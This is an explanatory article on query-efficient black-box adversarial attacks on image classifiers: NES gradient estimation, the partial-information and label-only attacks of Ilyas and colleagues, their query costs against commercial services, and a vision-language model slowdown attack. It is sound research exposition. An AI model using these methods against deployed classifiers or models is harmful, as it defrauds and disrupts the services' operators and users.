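# Black-box adversarial attacks by gradient estimation: the NES and bandit attacks of Ilyas and colleagues

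## What a black-box attacker can see and how many queries it can afford

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, usually with a probability for every label on its list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and a person can make them mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that it looks the same to the eye. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard example of a panda photograph and a near-copy that the network no longer labels "panda". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such changes by searching for those that most increased the network's prediction error. They noticed that a change made for one network could also fool another that they had trained on different pictures.

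That search used the network's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, and each input with its output counts as one query. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) posted a black-box attack that needs few queries in December 2017, as the preprint *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*. They replaced it with *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), which they presented at the ICML conference in July 2018. In the same month, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) posted *Prior Convictions*, the paper on bandit attacks, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2019.

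### What counts as success

An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier returns any wrong label. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 999 labels would count as success. A targeted attack must produce one wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, such as "dog" for a photograph of skiers. In the ICML paper, Ilyas and colleagues test targeted attacks and count a picture that ends up with some third label as a failure. *Prior Convictions* covers untargeted attacks, so the query counts in the two papers are not directly comparable.

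The change also has to stay small. In the ICML paper the attacker starts from a picture $x$, a target label $y_{adv}$ and a perturbation bound $\epsilon$, and must find a picture $x_{adv}$ that the classifier labels $y_{adv}$ and that satisfies

$$\|x_{adv} - x\|_\infty < \epsilon.$$

The l-infinity norm on the left is the largest change to any single value, where a value is one colour channel of one pixel. The experiments use $\epsilon = 0.05$ on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The other common choice is the l2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

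These two bounds allow quite different changes to an image, so a success rate measured under one does not carry over to the other. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 has an l2 length of only 1 but exceeds the l-infinity bound twentyfold. Shifting all 268,203 values of a 299-by-299 colour image by just under 0.05 stays within the l-infinity bound but has an l2 length of about 26.

### Projected gradient descent

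For an attacker who has the network's weights, finding such a picture is an ordinary optimisation problem. Let $L(x,y)$ be the classification loss, a number that is large when the network gives label $y$ a low probability. An untargeted attacker looks for the permitted picture with the highest loss on the correct label. The usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that uses only gradients:

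$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x_t + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\right)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each value in the picture, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down. Every value then moves by the step size $\eta$, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ returns any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original to the edge of its permitted range. The attacker repeats this until the label changes. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with $y_{adv}$ and subtracts the step, since the loss on the target label has to fall.

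Under an l2 bound, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks the whole change back to length $\epsilon$. Ilyas and colleagues explain in *Prior Convictions* that, for both norms, the chosen step has the largest inner product with the gradient among all steps of unit size in that norm, so locally it raises the loss the most.

Mądry and colleagues had good empirical reason to trust PGD. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They could not rule out an isolated point with much higher loss, but they conjectured that no other gradient-based method would find one reliably. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

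All of this depends on having $\nabla_x L$. Backpropagation computes it by applying the chain rule from the output back through every layer to the input, using each layer's weights. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) give this need for the weights as the reason the usual attacks do not work directly on a model that somebody else hosts. The attacker can learn the loss at any image they submit, but the model's answers do not include the gradient.

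### Three ways to restrict the attacker

The term "black-box" covers several levels of access to the target model. At one extreme, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) call "no-box" in *ZOO*, the attacker cannot query the target at all. Ilyas and colleagues start at the most permissive level, where the attacker may submit any input $x$ and receives the probability $P(y|x)$ for every class $y$. They then define three restrictions on this access, each motivated by a real service.

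In the query-limited setting, the attacker sees all class probabilities but can make only a limited number of queries, because of either money or time. Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, offered a detector for "not safe for work" pictures that returned the probability that a picture was unsafe. The detector had only two classes, so this probability also determined the other, and only the price limited the attacker. After the first 2,500 predictions, the detector cost upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 queries, so an attack with a million queries would cost about $2,400.

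In their 2017 preprint, Ilyas and colleagues note that the owner of a self-driving car could take it apart, override its input signals and query the network as often as they liked, while a commercial web service may limit the rate of queries. They count queries and ignore running time because running time mostly depends on the attacker's hardware.

In the partial-information setting, the attacker sees scores for only the top $k$ classes. These may be probabilities, or numbers that indicate relative confidence and do not sum to one. For example, Google Cloud Vision, a commercial labelling service that Ilyas and colleagues attacked, returned a list whose length varied from picture to picture, with "confidence scores" of unclear meaning. Google had published no full list of the possible labels. A targeted attacker may find that the target class is missing from the results. If the attacker wants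 a photo of skiers to be labelled "dog" but "dog" is not in the list, there is no score to increase, and querying slightly altered versions of the photo does not help.

In the label-only setting, the attacker sees the top $k$ labels in order, without scores. Google Photos labeled users' pictures this way, so an attacker could check only whether a label was present and where it stood in the list.

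The table shows what each attacker would receive for the same photograph, with invented numbers.

| Access | Answer to one query |
|---|---|
| Query-limited | skiing 0.62, snow 0.21, and so on down to dog 0.00004 |
| Partial-information, k = 2 | skiing 0.62, snow 0.21 |
| Label-only, k = 2 | skiing, snow |
| k = 1 with a score | skiing 0.62 |
| k = 1 without a score | skiing |

The last two rows both have $k=1$ but fall under different definitions. This is the partial-information setting if the classifier returns a score, and otherwise the most restrictive form of the label-only setting, which other researchers had named "decision-only". If the attacker changes the picture slightly and the score goes from 0.62 to 0.61, they have learned something about the slope. With only a label, the same change almost always returns "skiing" again, and any slope computed from the two answers is zero. Suya,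 Suri and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks.

The definitions also depend on the attacker's goal, as the case of one label with a score shows. An untargeted attacker only needs to lower the score for "skiing", which the classifier returns until the attack succeeds. A targeted attacker who wants "dog" learns nothing useful at the starting picture, because the classifier doesn't return the score for "dog" there. If the classifier has only two classes and returns a true probability, one score determines the other, so either attacker has complete information.

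The three settings can overlap in practice. The query limit restricts how many answers the attacker gets, and the other two restrict what an answer contains. A paid service that returns only a short list of scores restricts both.

### What an attacker could do in 2017

An attacker could attack a different network and hope that the resulting pictures also fooled the target. Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute network to do this. They collected a small set of pictures, for instance ten of each handwritten digit, queried the target for labels, and trained the substitute on them. Then they added a copy of each picture, shifted a little in a direction in which the substitute's output changed quickly, which doubled the set, and queried the target for the new labels. After a few rounds of this, they ran a white-box attack (one that uses the weights) on the substitute and sent the resulting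 pictures to the target. Models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google mislabelled 84.24%, 96.19% and 88.94% of these pictures.

Those are high rates for an attacker who sees only labels. But the attacks were untargeted, and the services ran models that the researchers themselves had trained on small datasets. Chen and colleagues retested the approach with targeted attacks and gave the substitute the same architecture as the target model, which should have helped. The best success rate was about 27% on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 11% on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They judged the method impractical for ImageNet because the substitute would have to be very large.

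Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested attacks at ImageNet scale on five ready-made networks, without using queries to train a substitute. Untargeted examples made for one network fooled another between 61% and 95% of the time. Targeted examples made for one network produced the target label on another at most 4% of the time. When they built each example against four networks at once, the fifth returned the target label for 11% to 46% of pictures, depending on the network.

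Part of the explanation is geometric. In the plane they plotted around one image, the networks' boundaries for the correct class nearly coincided, so a step that crosses one network's boundary tends to cross the others' too. But the networks' gradients were almost at right angles to each other, and the region for a chosen target label was much smaller in the network not used to build the example.

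They then tried Clarifai's general classifier, knowing nothing about its model or training data. Of 100 targeted examples built against several networks, 18% received labels close to the target, compared with 2% of those built against a single network. The 18% is rough because Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's, so the researchers had to judge closeness by eye, and an exact match was often impossible. But they allowed large changes to the images. The root-mean-square change was about 31 brightness steps, while Ilyas and colleagues limit the change in each value to about 13. Under that tighter bound, the success rate would probably have been even lower. The method worked well as an untargeted attack, since 76% of the same images received a label irrelevant to the true one.

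The other option was to stay with the target and measure its slope. Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, and Chen and colleagues both proposed attacks of this kind that year. The textbook method is finite differences. To find how a function $f$ of the classifier's output responds to value number $i$, raise that value slightly, lower it slightly, and compare the answers:

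$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $h$ is a small step (0.0001 in ZOO) and $e_i$ is a picture that is zero except for a 1 at value $i$. Each value requires two queries. Inception-v3, the ImageNet network that both ZOO and the ICML paper attack, takes as input pictures of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, so one full gradient takes $2 \times 299 \times 299 \times 3 = 536{,}406$ queries. A one-sided version, which compares every nudge with the same unchanged picture, needs 268,204. At Clarifai's price, the two-sided gradient, which is enough for a single step of PGD, would cost nearly $1,300.

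ZOO uses coordinate descent, which avoids computing the full gradient. At each iteration it picks 128 values, estimates the slope for those alone and updates them together. Chen and colleagues also reduced the number of values to adjust to 3,072 by having the attack search for a change of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarge it to cover the picture. If that is too coarse, the attack moves to finer grids and concentrates on the regions where the change has been largest so far.

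On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this method matched a strong white-box attack almost exactly. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, it succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images within 1,500 iterations. This took up to 384,000 queries per image, fewer than estimating one full gradient would take. The average l2 norm of its changes to the images was about three times that of the white-box attack.

Chen and colleagues report only one targeted attack on ImageNet. They used a picture of a bagel, which Inception-v3 labelled correctly with 97% confidence, and chose "grand piano" as the target, which started with a probability of 0.0006%. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after roughly 3.9 million queries, which would cost more than $9,000 at Clarifai's rate. They had picked this image because their untargeted attack had failed on it, so it is not an average case. The result is still consistent with the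 estimate by Ilyas and colleagues that earlier methods needed on the order of millions of queries for targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues did not compare their attack directly with ZOO, because ZOO minimises the l2 length of the change, while their attack keeps the change within an l-infinity bound.

*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2019) later reduced ZOO's average query count by at least 93%. By then, Ilyas and colleagues had already replaced probing one value at a time with the NES estimate, which changes every value in the picture at once along random directions.

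## Estimating the gradient from random directions

Natural evolution strategies (NES) are a family of methods for optimising functions that one can evaluate but not differentiate. An evolution strategy makes random variations of a candidate solution, scores them, and moves towards the ones that scored well. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) described the variations as a probability distribution and used calculus to work out which way to shift it. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) used a simplified version that varied neural networks' weights to train them to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Ilyas and colleagues used this version to vary the pixels of an image.

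### Deriving the estimate

Let $F(x)$ be the attacker's objective at picture $x$, for instance the loss on the target label, which the attacker can compute from the returned probabilities. NES replaces $F$ with its average over noisy copies of the picture:

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I)}\left[F(x + \sigma\delta)\right].$$

Here $\delta$ is a noise image with each value drawn from a standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Salimans and colleagues call such an average a "Gaussian-blurred" version of the original function.

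The blurred function has a gradient that needs no derivative of $F$. Write $\theta = x + \sigma\delta$ for a noisy copy and $\pi(\theta|x)$ for its probability density. Moving $x$ changes only the density, so

$$\nabla J(x) = \int F(\theta)\,\nabla_x \pi(\theta|x)\,d\theta = \int F(\theta)\,\pi(\theta|x)\,\nabla_x \log \pi(\theta|x)\,d\theta = \mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta)\,\nabla_x \log \pi(\theta|x)\right].$$

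The middle step uses the log-derivative identity, $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. It turns the integral back into an average, which the attacker can approximate by sampling. For Gaussian noise, $\nabla_x \log \pi(\theta|x) = (\theta - x)/\sigma^2 = \delta/\sigma$, which gives

$$\nabla J(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(x+\sigma\delta)\,\delta\right].$$

So the attacker queries some noisy copies, multiplies each noise picture by the score it received, and averages the results.

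In this form the estimate would be very noisy. To first order, $F(x+\sigma\delta)$ is $F(x)$ plus a small change, and only the change carries information. The constant part contributes $F(x)\,\delta/\sigma$, which averages to zero over many samples, but at $\sigma = 0.001$ it adds a random vector a thousand times $F(x)$ to every single one. Mirrored sampling removes it. For every $\delta_i$ the attacker also queries $-\delta_i$, and $F(x)$ cancels in the difference. With $n$ queries in $n/2$ pairs, the estimate is

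$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n/2}\sum_{i=1}^{n/2}\frac{F(x+\sigma\delta_i)-F(x-\sigma\delta_i)}{2\sigma}\,\delta_i \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n/2}\sum_{i=1}^{n/2}\langle\nabla F(x),\delta_i\rangle\,\delta_i.$$

The fraction is an ordinary finite difference along a random direction instead of one pixel value. Ilyas and colleagues present NES this way in their 2017 preprint.

The estimate is unbiased for the gradient of the blurred function $J$, which approaches the gradient of $F$ only as $\sigma$ shrinks. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, 2026) point out that $\nabla J(x)$ is the average of the true gradients at the noisy copies. At $\sigma = 0.001$ the blur is slight, because the noise typically changes a value by about a quarter of one brightness step.

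The "natural" in natural evolution strategies refers to a correction that makes no difference in this attack. Wierstra and colleagues also adapted the spread of the noise during the search, and the plain gradient made the updates unstable as the spread shrank. They therefore multiplied the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the distribution responds to a change in its parameters. Roith and colleagues calculate that this matrix is $I/\sigma^2$ when the noise has fixed and equal strength in every direction, so the natural gradient is the plain one times $\sigma^2$. Ilyas and colleagues used the plain gradient. Their attack keeps only the sign of each entry, so the rescaling would not change its steps.

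### The attack and its settings

The attack on a classifier that returns all probabilities is the targeted form of projected gradient descent (PGD), with $\hat g$ in place of the true gradient. Ilyas and colleagues set $\sigma = 0.001$, a population of $n = 50$, a step size of $\eta = 0.01$ and a perturbation bound of $\epsilon = 0.05$. At each step the attacker draws 25 noise pictures, adds each to the current image and subtracts it from the current image, sends the 50 results to the classifier, and combines the answers into $\hat g$. Every value in the image then moves by 0.01, within its permitted range. The authors also add momentum, which carries part of the previous steps' direction into the next one. (Their pseudocode loops over $n$ pairs, which would make 100 queries per step. The figures here follow their text, where 50 is the total.)

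Twenty-five directions are very few for a picture with 268,203 values. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, prove that the best estimate from $q$ random directions in $d$ dimensions has an expected squared cosine of $q/d$ with the true gradient. The cosine is therefore about

$$\sqrt{25/268{,}203} \approx 0.0097,$$

an angle of 89.4 degrees. By the same arithmetic, $\hat g$ is about 100 times as long as the true gradient, and nearly all of that length is error. If the gradient's entries are spread roughly like a bell curve, 50.3% of the signs in $\hat g$ are correct, against 50% for coin flips.

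The squared length of the estimate $\hat g$ is about $d/25$ times that of the gradient. The ICML paper contains a bound that seems to imply the two are close with high probability, but it holds for the suitably scaled list of measured slopes, not for $\hat g$.

### Why such a poor estimate is enough

The estimate is poor, but for small $\sigma$ it never points against the gradient, because its inner product with the gradient is the average of $\langle\nabla F,\delta_i\rangle^2$ over the sampled directions, which cannot be negative.

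An attack doesn't need an accurate gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues computed the true gradient for each of 1,000 random ImageNet images, kept the correct sign for a chosen share of the entries, and set the other signs at random. They took a single untargeted step of size 0.05. When they kept a randomly chosen 20% of the signs, the classifier misclassified more than 60% of the images.

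That is still a much better direction than one NES estimate provides. Half of the random signs are right by chance, so about 60% of all signs were correct in this experiment, compared with 50.3% for NES. The rest of the explanation is that the attack combines estimates over many steps. While the gradient changes slowly, the useful parts of these estimates point the same way, and their independent errors partly cancel. If the gradient stayed fixed, averaging the estimates from 231 steps would use 5,775 directions and raise the cosine to about 0.15. The real attack loses some of this improvement because it takes signs and clips at every step, so 0.15 is only a rough guide, but it is in the range where the experiment with 20% of the signs worked.

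### Results with all class probabilities

Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 random ImageNet images, each with a randomly chosen target label, against an Inception-v3 network with 78% accuracy. They used the same settings for every image and allowed up to one million queries per image. The attack produced the target label for 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps of 50 queries. That many queries would cost about $28 at Clarifai's price. Measuring one full gradient pixel by pixel takes 46 times as many queries as the median attack.

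In the preprint, Ilyas and colleagues report means instead of medians. The attack took a mean of 24,780 queries on ImageNet, also with 99.2% success, and 4,910 on the small images of CIFAR-10, with 99.6% success. The ImageNet mean is more than twice the later median, so a minority of difficult images probably accounts for much of the total queries.

The ImageNet pictures have 87 times as many values as the CIFAR-10 pictures, but the attack needed only five times as many queries. General theory for this kind of optimisation predicts that the number of queries grows in proportion to the dimension. Salimans and colleagues argue that the relevant dimension is the problem's effective dimension, which can be far smaller than the number of parameters. Another likely reason is that the same limit on each pixel value allows a change with nine times the Euclidean length in the larger picture. The two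 networks also differ, so these two results are not enough to establish how the number of queries scales with dimension.

Ilyas and colleagues say their method needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation methods such as ZOO, but no head-to-head test supports that figure. ZOO uses a different measure of distance and runs for a fixed budget instead of stopping at the first success. The difference in queries is probably large, but its size is uncertain.

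NES is also not the strongest evolution strategy for this job. *Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026) names CMA-ES, which learns how the noise in different coordinates should vary together, as the state of the art in the field. A full table of those relationships for an Inception-v3 picture would have about 36 billion distinct entries, so attackers either keep only the diagonal or search on a coarser grid of pixels. In Roith and colleagues' targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, NES needed 1,823 queries on average and a diagonal version of CMA-ES needed 840, with no failures for either. Consensus-based optimisation, which pulls a group of candidate pictures towards their best members, needed 494. On targeted ImageNet attacks over a coarser grid, CMA-ES did best, with no failures and about a third fewer queries than NES, though Roith and colleagues took its figures from an earlier study. NES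 failed on 1.7% of images, while consensus-based optimisation failed on 3.5% and needed more queries than NES.

### Is the estimate close to optimal?

Although each estimate is poor, Ilyas and colleagues argue in *Prior Convictions* that an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance cannot do much better with the same 50 answers. They define the task as using a limited number of queries to find a unit vector $\hat g$ that maximizes the expected inner product with the true gradient $g$. Their argument has four premises.

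1. **Queries are linear measurements.** Each finite difference gives the inner product of $g$ with a direction that the attacker chose. With $k$ directions as the rows of a matrix $A$, the attacker knows $y = Ag$. Since $k$ is far below $d$, infinitely many gradients fit the answers.
2. **The gradient is arbitrary.** If it were sparse, with a few large entries and the rest near zero, the methods of compressive sensing could recover it from few measurements. The authors examined the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images in three bases (pixels, wavelets and principal components) and found no strong sparsity in any of them.
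3. **Least squares is the best estimator.** Of all the vectors that fit the answers, it picks the shortest, $\hat g_{LSQ} = A^T(AA^T)^{-1}y$.
4. **NES is nearly the same as least squares.** Apart from its scale, the NES estimate is $A^Ty$. The two differ only by the factor $(AA^T)^{-1}$, and random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so $AA^T$ is close to the identity matrix.

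The published proofs of the last two premises have gaps. The checks that follow are not in the paper.

For the third premise, Ilyas and colleagues prove that least squares has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator when the measurements contain Gaussian noise. The proof uses the Cramér-Rao bound, which limits how precise an unbiased estimator can be and requires the inverse of the Fisher matrix. Here the Fisher matrix is $A^TA$ divided by the noise variance. This $d \times d$ matrix has rank at most $k$, so it has no inverse when $k < d$. No unbiased estimator exists in that case, because the part of $g$ perpendicular to every queried direction doesn't affect the measurements.

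In their main text, Ilyas and colleagues claim this form of optimality only for $k = d$. For $k$ far below $d$, they cite a 1994 theorem by Ron Meir that least squares has the lowest variance among estimators that fit the measurements exactly. The theorem doesn't settle the question either, because NES does not fit the measurements exactly and low variance is a different goal from a large inner product.

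Cheng and colleagues show that, given the measured slopes, the direction with the highest squared cosine is the projection of $g$ onto the span of the queried directions, which is exactly $\hat g_{LSQ}$. Any component an attacker added from outside that span would be a guess, and if the gradient is equally likely to point any way there, the guess lowers the expected inner product. So the third premise holds if the attacker has no gradient prior, meaning no information about the gradient before querying.

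For the fourth premise, *Prior Convictions* bounds the difference $\langle\hat g_{LSQ}, g\rangle - \langle\hat g_{NES}, g\rangle$. For $k = 100$ and $d = 300{,}000$, the bound is $\frac{5}{4}\|g\|^2$, which the paper describes as non-vacuous. But the first term is the squared length of a projection of $g$, so it is at most $\|g\|^2$, and the second term is never negative. The difference therefore can't exceed $\|g\|^2$ for any choice of directions, and the bound is vacuous. One cause is a mistake in the proof, which multiplies by $d$ where the sum has only $k$ terms.

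The near-equality is true all the same, and a standard result on random matrices is enough to show it. By a corollary in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010), the singular values of a $d \times k$ matrix of standard normal entries lie between $\sqrt d - \sqrt k - t$ and $\sqrt d + \sqrt k + t$ with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-t^2/2}$. The rows of $A$ are scaled by $1/\sqrt d$, so the eigenvalues of $AA^T$ lie within

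$$\left(1 \pm \left(\sqrt{k/d} + t/\sqrt{d}\right)\right)^2.$$

For $k = 100$ and $d = 300{,}000$, $\sqrt{k/d}$ is 0.018, which puts the eigenvalues within about 4% of 1. Setting $t = 3$ widens the range to 5% and makes it hold with a probability of at least 97%. The two inner products then differ by about 5% at most. Ilyas and colleagues defined the task for unit vectors, for which the agreement is closer. NES then reaches at least 99.8% of the cosine that least squares reaches, by Kantorovich's inequality, which limits how far a matrix with such eigenvalues can turn a vector.

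This holds only while $k$ is small compared with $d$. With as many directions as dimensions, least squares recovers the gradient exactly, while the NES estimate's cosine similarity with the gradient is only about 0.71. *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization* (2019) reports that solving the linear system also takes fewer samples than averaging in optimisation generally.

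The optimality result also covers only how the attacker uses the measured slopes, not how to obtain them. Mirrored sampling uses two queries per slope. An attacker who compared every noisy copy with one shared query at $x$ would get 50 slopes from 51 queries and raise the cosine by a factor of about 1.4, provided that the loss is nearly linear over such short distances. The result also doesn't show that random directions are better than single pixels. For an arbitrary gradient, the slopes of 25 randomly chosen pixel values capture the same expected share, $25/d$, of its squared length. Gaussian directions have an advantage under an l-infinity bound because the attacker can then change every value in the picture at once, while 25 pixel slopes justify changing only 25 values.

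### Other objectives

The derivation does not require $F$ to be a classification loss. In the preprint, Ilyas and colleagues set $F$ to the average log-probability of the target label over random rotations of up to 30 degrees. The classifier assigned the target label to the ten resulting images in 95.7% of rotations on average. Each image took 3.78 million queries, with a perturbation bound of 0.1.

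*VLMInferSlow* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applies the estimator to vision-language models, which write text about a picture. Its attack makes the model write more than it needs to, which wastes the operator's time and energy. The objective combines the length of the output, the probability that the model ends its text at each point, and the unpredictability of its word choices. Length is a whole number and has no useful gradient, but its average over noisy pictures does, and NES can estimate that gradient.

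They query five mirrored pairs at each of 500 iterations, or about 5,000 queries per picture. The attack lengthened captions for photographs from the MS-COCO collection by 52% to 128%, depending on the model. Some of this increase may not need optimisation, since plain JPEG compression lengthened the captions of one model, BLIP, by 29%, though it altered the pictures far more. The attack outperformed both white-box attacks that Wang and colleagues tested on two of the four models, and one of them on the other two.

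The attacker needs the model's word probabilities as well as its text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack's many iterations make it less effective where a service limits the rate of requests. They also cite the ICML paper's bound on the estimate's length as a theoretical guarantee, but that bound does not apply to the estimate. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an estimate from five directions has an expected cosine of about 0.006 with the true gradient.

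## Attacks that see only a few scores or only labels

The basic NES attack needs the target label's score for every query. Suppose a service returns only its top label and that label's score, and an attacker wants it to classify a photo of skiers as "dog". If the service labels the photo and all its noisy copies "skiing", the attacker never sees a score for "dog" and can't estimate its gradient.

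Lowering the visible score for "skiing" would not help, because the picture would eventually cross into a neighbouring class, perhaps "snow", that the attacker could not choose.

### Starting from a picture of the target class

Ilyas and colleagues instead start with a real photograph of a dog and gradually turn it into the photo of the skiers while keeping the label "dog". The classifier therefore returns a score for "dog" throughout, and NES can estimate the gradient from it.

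The attacker keeps the picture inside a box around the original $x$, which contains every picture whose values all lie within $\epsilon$ of those in $x$. The algorithm alternates between two goals:

$$\epsilon_t = \min \epsilon' \ \text{ such that } \ \mathrm{rank}\left(y_{adv}\,|\,\Pi_{\epsilon'}(x^{(t-1)})\right) < k,$$

$$x^{(t)} = \arg\max_{x'} P\left(y_{adv}\,|\,\Pi_{\epsilon_{t-1}}(x')\right).$$

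The first line shrinks the box as far as the target label allows. The second raises the target's score inside the box, which makes room for more shrinking. Here the top label has rank 0. (The paper counts from 1, but then neither this condition nor its formula for the label-only score would work at $k=1$.)

In practice the attacker approximates both goals in small steps:

1. Set $\epsilon$ to 0.5 and clip the dog photograph into the box.
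2. Estimate the gradient of the target's score with 50 queries, and take a step that raises the score.
3. Query the new picture. If the target has left the top $k$, try smaller steps.
4. If even the smallest step fails, go back to the previous picture, widen the box again and halve the size of later reductions.
5. Otherwise keep the new picture and reduce $\epsilon$ by 0.001.

The attack ends when $\epsilon$ has reached 0.05 and the target is the top label. For example, a pixel value might be 0.9 in the skiers' snow and 0.2 in the dog photograph. The first clip raises it from 0.2 to 0.4. The value is at least 0.7 when $\epsilon$ has shrunk to 0.2, and at least 0.85 at the end. The final picture meets the same bound as one from the basic attack.

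Ilyas and colleagues tested the hardest case, $k=1$, where "dog" has to stay the top label throughout. The attack succeeded on 93.6% of 1,000 ImageNet images, with a median of 49,624 queries, 4.3 times the median for an attacker who sees all probabilities. The published settings account for part of the increase. Shrinking the box from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes 450 reductions, and at 50 queries per reduction, the gradient estimates alone would use 22,500 queries. The released code contains further optimisations, so the real share may be smaller.

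In the preprint, Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack with the top ten scores visible. It succeeded on 95.5% of images with a mean of 104,342 queries, which is 4.2 times the mean for full access. Seeing ten scores instead of one therefore seems to have saved few queries, though the settings may have changed between the two papers. This is expected, because the algorithm uses only the target's own score. A larger $k$ just lets the target fall further down the list before the attacker has to back off.

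### Turning labels into a score

In the label-only setting there is no score even for the target. Ilyas and colleagues build a substitute, the proxy score, from the labels of noisy copies. They first give each picture a whole-number score for the target's place in the list,

$$R(x) = k - \mathrm{rank}(y_{adv}|x),$$

with 0 if the target is missing. They then average it over $m$ copies with uniform random noise of at most $\mu$ per value:

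$$\hat S(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R(x + \mu\delta_i), \qquad \delta_i \sim \mathcal{U}[-1,1].$$

With $k=1$, $\hat S$ is the share of noisy copies that keep the target label. If 30 of 50 copies are labelled "dog", the score is 0.6. If a slightly different picture gets 33 of 50, its score is 0.66 and the attacker should move towards it. Ilyas and colleagues call this property noise robustness in a blog post. The attacker substitutes $\hat S$ for the hidden probability and runs the partial-information algorithm unchanged.

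The proxy score is informative only very close to the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer switches between "dog" and something else. Farther from the boundary, either all 50 copies are labeled "dog" or none are, so small movements leave the score at exactly 1 or 0 and the estimated slope is zero.

By a rough calculation, the attacker gets a usable slope only when the picture is a few thousandths or less from the boundary, in Euclidean distance, while the whole permitted change can have a length of 26. Ilyas and colleagues set $\mu = 0.001$. If the boundary is locally flat, noise of this size typically moves a picture towards or away from it by $0.001/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.0006. A score of 0.6 then means that the picture is only about 0.00015 from the boundary. At a distance of 0.002, all 50 copies nearly always get the same answer. The NES samples add a shift of about 0.001,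 which extends the usable zone to a few thousandths.

So the label-only attack depends on the shrinking box, which keeps pushing the picture back to where it almost loses the label. The label-only gradient estimate in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) is also valid only near the decision boundary, but that attack finds the boundary more directly, with a binary search between the current picture and the original before each estimate.

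Each of the 50 NES samples needs its own proxy score, and each proxy score takes 50 queries, so one gradient estimate takes 2,500 queries. The attack succeeded on 90% of the 100 images Ilyas and colleagues used, with a median of 2.7 million queries. With so few images, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%, and the attack may succeed as often as the attack that sees scores.

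| What the attacker sees | Images | Success | Median queries | Cost at Clarifai's 2018 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

Besides money, attackers face limits on query rate and the risk of detection. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report that Google's service allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019. At that rate, the second attack takes 28 minutes and the third takes 25 hours. They also point out that a service could treat many similar queries as fraud.

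The last two medians differ by a factor of 54, close to the 50 queries that each proxy score takes. Both attacks therefore need roughly 1,000 gradient estimates, and almost all of the extra queries come from the noisy copies.

Many of those queries look avoidable. The NES formula needs no derivative of the objective, so it also works when the objective jumps between 0 and 1. An attacker can therefore give every query its own random direction, adding the direction if the image keeps the target label and subtracting it if not, instead of spending 50 queries on one score. HopSkipJumpAttack does essentially this. On a flat boundary, the cosine between such an estimate from $N$ labels and the true gradient is about $0.8\sqrt{N/d}$, or 0.077 for 2,500 queries on an Inception-v3 image. The proxy-score method gets 25 slopes from the same queries, and even if it measured them perfectly, the cosine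 would be about 0.0097, an eighth as much.

### The Boundary Attack

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), released in the same month as the preprint, introduced a label-only attack that estimates no gradient. This Boundary Attack also starts from a picture of the target class. At each step, the attacker makes a random change that keeps the distance to the original the same, and checks whether the picture keeps the target label. If it does, the attacker moves the picture slightly towards the original and checks again. The attacker discards any step that loses the label. The attacker also adjusts the size of the random changes so that about half of them keep the label, a sign that the boundary is nearly flat at that scale.

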